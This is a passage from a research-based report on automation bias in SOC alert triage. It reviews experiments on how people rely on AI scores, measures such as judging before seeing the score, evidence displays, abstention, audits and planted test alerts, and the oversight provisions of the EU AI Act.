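People sometimes notice that a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's account, which gave them evidence the tool lacked. This study of real decisions is the closest parallel to Luis and his change records.

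An override can be wrong even when the person making it has evidence that the classifier lacks. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman and two colleagues studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. The information they gained from meeting applicants seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

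In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists can also give an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. The radiologists treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Seeing the predictions didn't uniformly improve their diagnoses, while having more information about the patient did. The researchers concluded that, unless people can correct these two mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to both.

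Other results are more favourable. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a study, published a week after the eye-tracking results, in which AI help brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

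*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found that people and AI together did better than people alone when people were stronger (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Microsoft's phishing trial fits this pattern. Analysts did better with the agent's verdicts than without them, but worse than the agent alone, which was right on 92% of the emails even with the errors planted in its verdicts.

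*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from October that covers more studies, has a similar result. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Only 171 of those results also measured the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). More than 90% of the variation among the results seems to reflect real differences between studies, so the average is a poor predictor for any one SOC.

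The overall loss has exceptions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, and that the combination tended to do better than either alone when the task was to create content. However, triage is a decision task, and they found losses on decision tasks.

Leaving analysts out of tasks the tool does better makes sense only if the measure of performance reflects how serious each kind of error is for the SOC. The 92% in Microsoft's trial gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm, but analysts' review became worthwhile once a miss counted for ten times as much. Whether the tool or the analyst does better can also depend on the type of alert. A classifier may be better than analysts at recognising malware but worse at recognising a planned backup.

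### Carrying the findings over to alert triage

Experience helped in most of the medical studies. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, each step up through four bands of experience lowered reliance on the AI by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In triage, the least experienced analysts usually see the most alerts, so over-reliance is probably most common in tier 1. But Goddard's review also found that inexperienced users gained the most from automated advice, and the pilots show that professional training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. Knowledge of the particular network may matter more than years in the job, since Luis couldn't have learned from ten years of triage elsewhere that his company was moving its backups that night.

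The size of these effects shouldn't carry over to alert triage, because the tools in the experiments were wrong so often. The simulated aid failed on 12% of events, the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set were wrong in 30% of cases, and the software in the eye-tracking study was wrong in 47%. Cancer was also present in 40 of that study's 60 mammograms, while real attacks may be a tiny share of a SOC's queue. With a more accurate tool, an analyst would have fewer wrong verdicts to accept but might accept a larger share of them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

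Reducing the number of alerts may help less than SOC managers hope. Rosbach and colleagues' ten-second limit increased reliance on the AI only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54. Specialists reversed correct judgements equally often with and without the limit, but when they did so under it, their estimates were further from the truth. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to check. An analyst with a short queue may therefore still accept a score if checking it means searching five systems.

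Feedback was scarce in the experiments, as it is in triage. Skitka's students learned how they had done only after the practice rounds. In the eye-tracking study, it took three years of follow-up to establish that some mammograms showed no cancer. But more feedback wouldn't necessarily help people judge how much to trust a classifier. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a person.

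In one respect, triage suits human review better than the medical experiments did, because an analyst can consult a change record or ask a colleague, while radiologists mostly judged the same image as the AI. Experience at the child-abuse hotline suggests that people can catch wrong scores when they have such extra information, provided they use it. But intruders, unlike tumours, adapt to avoid detection, so an analyst has less reason than a radiologist to assume that a tool's past accuracy will last.

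## What reduces automation bias, and at what cost

A SOC that wants analysts to look at the evidence behind a score can change what they see on screen or how it organises and checks their work. Researchers have tested most of the screen changes, usually on people who aren't security analysts, but very few of the workflow changes.

### Judging before seeing the score

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the tool's answer. In triage, for example, the screen could hide the score until the analyst enters a provisional verdict.

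In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised them. In some rounds, they saw its advice and reasons immediately. In others, the forcing rounds, they had to click a button for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

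People followed wrong advice 64% of the time when they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised the share of correct answers on those meals from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct with it, 56% without). People did better when the AI's advice was wrong but worse when it was right, where the averages imply a fall from about 72% correct to 67%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly describes other studies in which forcing reduced over-reliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. A SOC might welcome this trade for benign verdicts, because forcing should prevent some missed attacks while adding false alarms. For malicious verdicts, forcing should prevent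 some false alarms but add missed attacks, which is usually a bad trade.

Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

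The order of information seems to matter by itself. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. A SOC that shows the score last should therefore expect analysts to ignore some correct scores. It also has to keep the queue from revealing the score, since an analyst who opens the top alert in a sorted list already knows that it scored high. Shuffling alerts within broad score bands would help.

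*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* proposes that people also write down at least one alternative explanation, then ask what evidence would distinguish it from the AI's. For Luis's file server, the two explanations are theft and a planned backup, and the change record would distinguish them. The proposal is plausible but purely theoretical.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that goes further and never shows people the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The paper simulates this with about 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. The method beat giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

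The gain came mainly from reducing under-reliance on the AI. When the AI was right and disagreed with someone's first answer, that person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The method was still better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

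Error rates from Microsoft's phishing trial give a rough idea of how this would work in triage. The figures below are for a queue of 25 emails, five of them phishing, where an agent misses one attack and raises one false alarm.

| Who decides | Missed attacks | False alarms | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst without AI | 0.89 | 7.1 | 0 |
| One analyst who sees the agent's verdicts | 0.94 | 3.2 | 0 |
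| An analyst and the agent separately, with a second analyst for disagreements | 0.44 | 3.1 | 8.7 |

Separate judgements would halve the missed attacks for about a third more work. The calculation overstates the benefit, though, because it assumes that two analysts make mistakes independently, when an email that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

A tool can also present what it found and leave the conclusion to the analyst. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. A biased AI that recommended an action led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as without it. A triage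 tool that worked this way would show "large transfer to an address new to this network" instead of "malicious: isolate the server". Analysts may also find it easier to ignore correct alerts presented this way.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) compared ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some its three most relevant paragraphs, and some a language model's explanation of why the answer was right. Paragraphs and explanations both saved time compared with the full article. People with the paragraphs judged the facts about as well as those with the full article, but people with explanations caught fewer errors. For complicated facts, the full article may have been the safest choice. The closest equivalent in a SOC would be to show the few relevant log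 entries beside the alert, with a link to the rest.

The entries should be on the alert page itself. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 online workers could open the evidence behind an AI's fact-check in the same window, and they rated that evidence the most useful information they had. They used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

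Evidence that is easy to check needn't slow analysts down. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their companion, which presented its findings in the same form as a manual investigation, saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. The estimate is rough because it compares recorded times with how long analysts said the work used to take.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations often fail to reduce automation bias because they make people accept more of a system's answers, whether right or wrong. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a large 2025 experiment found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less over-reliance.

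The effort of checking probably explains much of the difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An analyst can check "This server has never contacted this address before" with one search, but checking "The activity is consistent with data theft" takes a whole investigation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more, so shortening an explanation to make people think isn't obviously better.

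*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested explanations in alert triage. In the experiment, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation and four kinds of supporting information.

| Information with the recommendation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
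| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

A confidence score by itself did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. But each person judged only four alerts of each kind, and nobody worked without the AI. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so better explanations might have exposed the AI's mistakes or only persuaded people to follow advice that was usually right.

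### The tool's record on this type of alert

A screen can show how often past alerts with similar scores were malicious. In the earlier example of the tool that scored sign-in alerts at 0.8, it might read "31 of the last 50 sign-in alerts with this score were malicious". This figure corrects for the local base rate and for poor calibration on one type of alert, without the analyst having to do any arithmetic.

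With only fifty alerts, the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 75%, and for rare types of alert the range would be too wide to help. The record also depends on knowing how closed alerts turned out.

There is little direct evidence that telling analysts an agent's error rate reduces over-reliance. Bono told analysts that 5% of the agent's benign verdicts were wrong, and they still accepted nearly half of the planted errors. Every analyst who saw the verdicts also saw that figure, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

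### Letting the tool abstain

A tool can abstain when its prediction is uncertain. Conformal prediction is a way to do this with a guaranteed error rate. The tool returns a set of possible labels, and a set containing both "malicious" and "benign" amounts to abstaining.

Suppose a SOC has 99 alerts with known outcomes that the classifier didn't train on, and it wants the tool's set of labels to include the right one 90% of the time. For each alert, the software subtracts the classifier's probability for the correct label from 1. If the classifier gave an alert a 0.92 probability of being an attack, the result is 0.08 if it was an attack and 0.92 if it was harmless. The software sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and picks the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that result is 0.70, the tool will include any label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

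| Probability malicious | Probability benign | Set returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | Malicious |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Malicious, benign |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Benign |

On average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right label even if the classifier is badly calibrated, though a poor classifier will abstain more often. The guarantee holds only if new alerts resemble the 99 alerts, so drift and deliberate evasion can break it.

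The guarantee is also limited because it covers only the error rate across all alerts. When the tool abstains by giving both labels, it can't be wrong, so every mistake falls on an alert with a single label. If it abstains on half of the alerts and 10% of all its sets are wrong, it is wrong on 20% of the alerts where it gives a verdict. When attacks are rare, a tool could meet its target while labeling every attack benign.

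A SOC can guard against missed attacks by setting the cutoff for the malicious label using only known attacks. This cutoff still works if the base rate changes, as long as the attacks themselves look the same. Keeping the malicious label on 95% of attacks requires at least 19 known attacks, and keeping it on 99% requires at least 99. With fewer, the tool has to include "malicious" in every alert's label set, so it can't safely close any alerts.

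Cresswell and colleagues reported in 2024 that people classified images and text more accurately with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. But those tasks had many possible labels, so a set could narrow the choice. An analyst who gets the set "malicious or benign" learns only that the classification is uncertain. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025) suggests also giving the reason for the uncertainty, such as missing data or conflicting signals, though it reports no tests.

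Abstaining takes up analysts' time, and it works only if the tool assigns low confidence to the alerts it would otherwise misclassify. The malware classifiers that Herzog and colleagues tested often failed to do this.

### Rules for closing and for acting

A SOC can require stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, as AIDA does. To close an alert, an analyst might have to name the record that explains the activity, or list the searches that would have revealed an attack. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on analysts, and it will send more harmless alerts to tier 2.

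Since different actions need different thresholds, a SOC also needs rules for which responses a tool may take alone. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* would let tools act alone only when the risk is low, and would require an analyst's approval for any action with a large effect. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully automatic, matched to the risk and complexity of the task. A SOC can also look for a response that is easier to undo. Luis might limit the file server's outgoing traffic for half an hour while he finds its owner, which would do less damage than disconnecting the server.

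Agreeing and disagreeing with the tool should take the same effort. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. This is evidence against the common proposal, found in *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, that analysts should enter a reason whenever they override the tool. If only overrides need a reason, analysts will probably override less. A SOC could ask for a short reason whether analysts agree or disagree.

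### Auditing closed alerts

None of these measures tells a SOC how many attacks its analysts close by mistake. For that, someone has to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. If 1 closed alert in 500 is malicious, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (499/500)ⁿ.

If 1 in 500 alerts is an attack, auditors need to review a random sample of 1,497 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per alert, that takes about 125 hours. If auditors recognise only 85% of the attacks they look at, they need to review 1,761 alerts. If they recognise every attack but only 1 in 10,000 alerts is one, they need to review almost 30,000.

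One miss in 1,497 alerts is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 59,000. A sample with no misses is useful mainly for setting an upper limit on that rate. If 300 alerts contain no miss, the SOC can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 100.

A SOC can save effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the 10% of closures with the highest scores contain half of the wrongly closed alerts, and 1 in 100 closures in that group is wrong. Auditing a random sample of 299 of them then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly closed alert. The SOC should still sample some of the remaining closures, because they will include the model's confident mistakes. Auditors also shouldn't see the score or the first analyst's verdict until they have decided, or they may repeat the same mistake.

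### Planted cases, training and records of overrides

A SOC can measure over-reliance with far less work by planting test cases. It puts simulated attacks into the normal queue with a wrong benign verdict or a low score, and counts how many the analysts catch. Airport security does something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that they were tests. If analysts missed 10 of 40 planted attacks, the true miss rate would probably be between 13% and 41%, which is imprecise but still more than most SOCs know. The measured rate may be too low, because planted cases make attacks more common and so easier to spot. Someone also has to stop an escalated test before it reaches a customer or causes a server to be shut down.

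Planted cases also let analysts see the tool fail, which seems to help. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not enough to remove the risk.

Teaching people about bias works less consistently. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which this training reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals, and a study in which it made no difference to medical students. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, a warning about both kinds of error reduced only one of them. A SOC would probably do better to train analysts on its own tool's past mistakes than on psychology.

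A SOC can find mistakes in how analysts rely on confidence scores by recording every override and, later, its outcome. A low override rate alone could mean that the tool is excellent or that analysts have stopped checking it. Outcomes can show which is true only if the SOC follows up on decisions that accept the tool's score as well as those that overrule it, so the audit sample should include high-scoring alerts that analysts close.

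### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems. It applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

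Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions allowed for policing and border control. For other systems, it sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and questions whether requiring awareness of the bias is enough.

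These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

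Ordinary SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas and electricity supplies, but recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. So an alert classifier wouldn't become high-risk just because a power company uses it. The status of tools that score employees as possible insider threats is less clear, because the list also covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. Much would depend on what the vendor intends the tool to do.

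### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies, Ben Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't reliably recognise an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security. A government can justify adopting a flawed tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the agency or the vendor. Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it in practice, and then submit that evidence to public review.

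The same thing could happen in a SOC. A vendor whose tool has a high error rate can say that analysts always make the final decision, even if they have only two minutes per alert.

One reply to Green is that imperfect oversight still prevents harm. Analysts in Microsoft's trial caught 54% of the planted misses, and call screeners at the child-abuse hotline often noticed wrong scores. Green could accept both results, since he objects to treating oversight as a sufficient safeguard without measuring it. Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it has rules on accuracy, data quality and risk management as well as oversight. That is a fair answer for high-risk systems, but it doesn't help with ordinary SOC tools, where the analyst may be the only safeguard.

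Another reply, which Berger and colleagues note, is that society can hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable, but not an algorithm. But accountability is fair only if the person had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Johann Laux suggested in 2023 that institutions should design oversight assuming that overseers will sometimes fail. For a SOC, that again means audits and planted cases, which supply the evidence Green asks for. A SOC that won't pay for them has little basis for calling its analysts a safeguard.

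### A triage procedure

The steps below combine the measures an individual analyst can apply. They take several minutes, so a busy SOC can't use them for every alert. It could reserve them for alerts where a mistake would do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. For common, low-risk types, it could rely on audited automatic rules.

| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the alert and its log entries before looking at the score. Note a provisional verdict and the likeliest alternative explanation. | Judging first: tested outside security, with mixed results. Noting an alternative: inferred. |
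| 2. Look up the record that would best separate the two explanations, such as the change calendar or the equipment register. | Inferred, with some support from the child-abuse hotline. |
| 3. Look at the score and at how often similar alerts with that score were malicious. | Scores: tested, with mixed results. Records by alert type: inferred. |
| 4. If the score conflicts with the provisional verdict, ask a colleague to judge the alert without seeing either. | Tested only in simulations with data from other fields. |
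| 5. Close the alert if a record explains the activity, or if a thorough search leaves the chance of an attack below the SOC's threshold. Otherwise escalate it. | Inferred. Tests of a similar rule used language models, not analysts. |
| 6. Before acting against an account or machine, check the threshold for that action and choose the response that is easiest to undo. | Inferred from the cost calculation. |
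| 7. Record the score, the verdict and the deciding evidence, whether or not they agree. | Inferred. |
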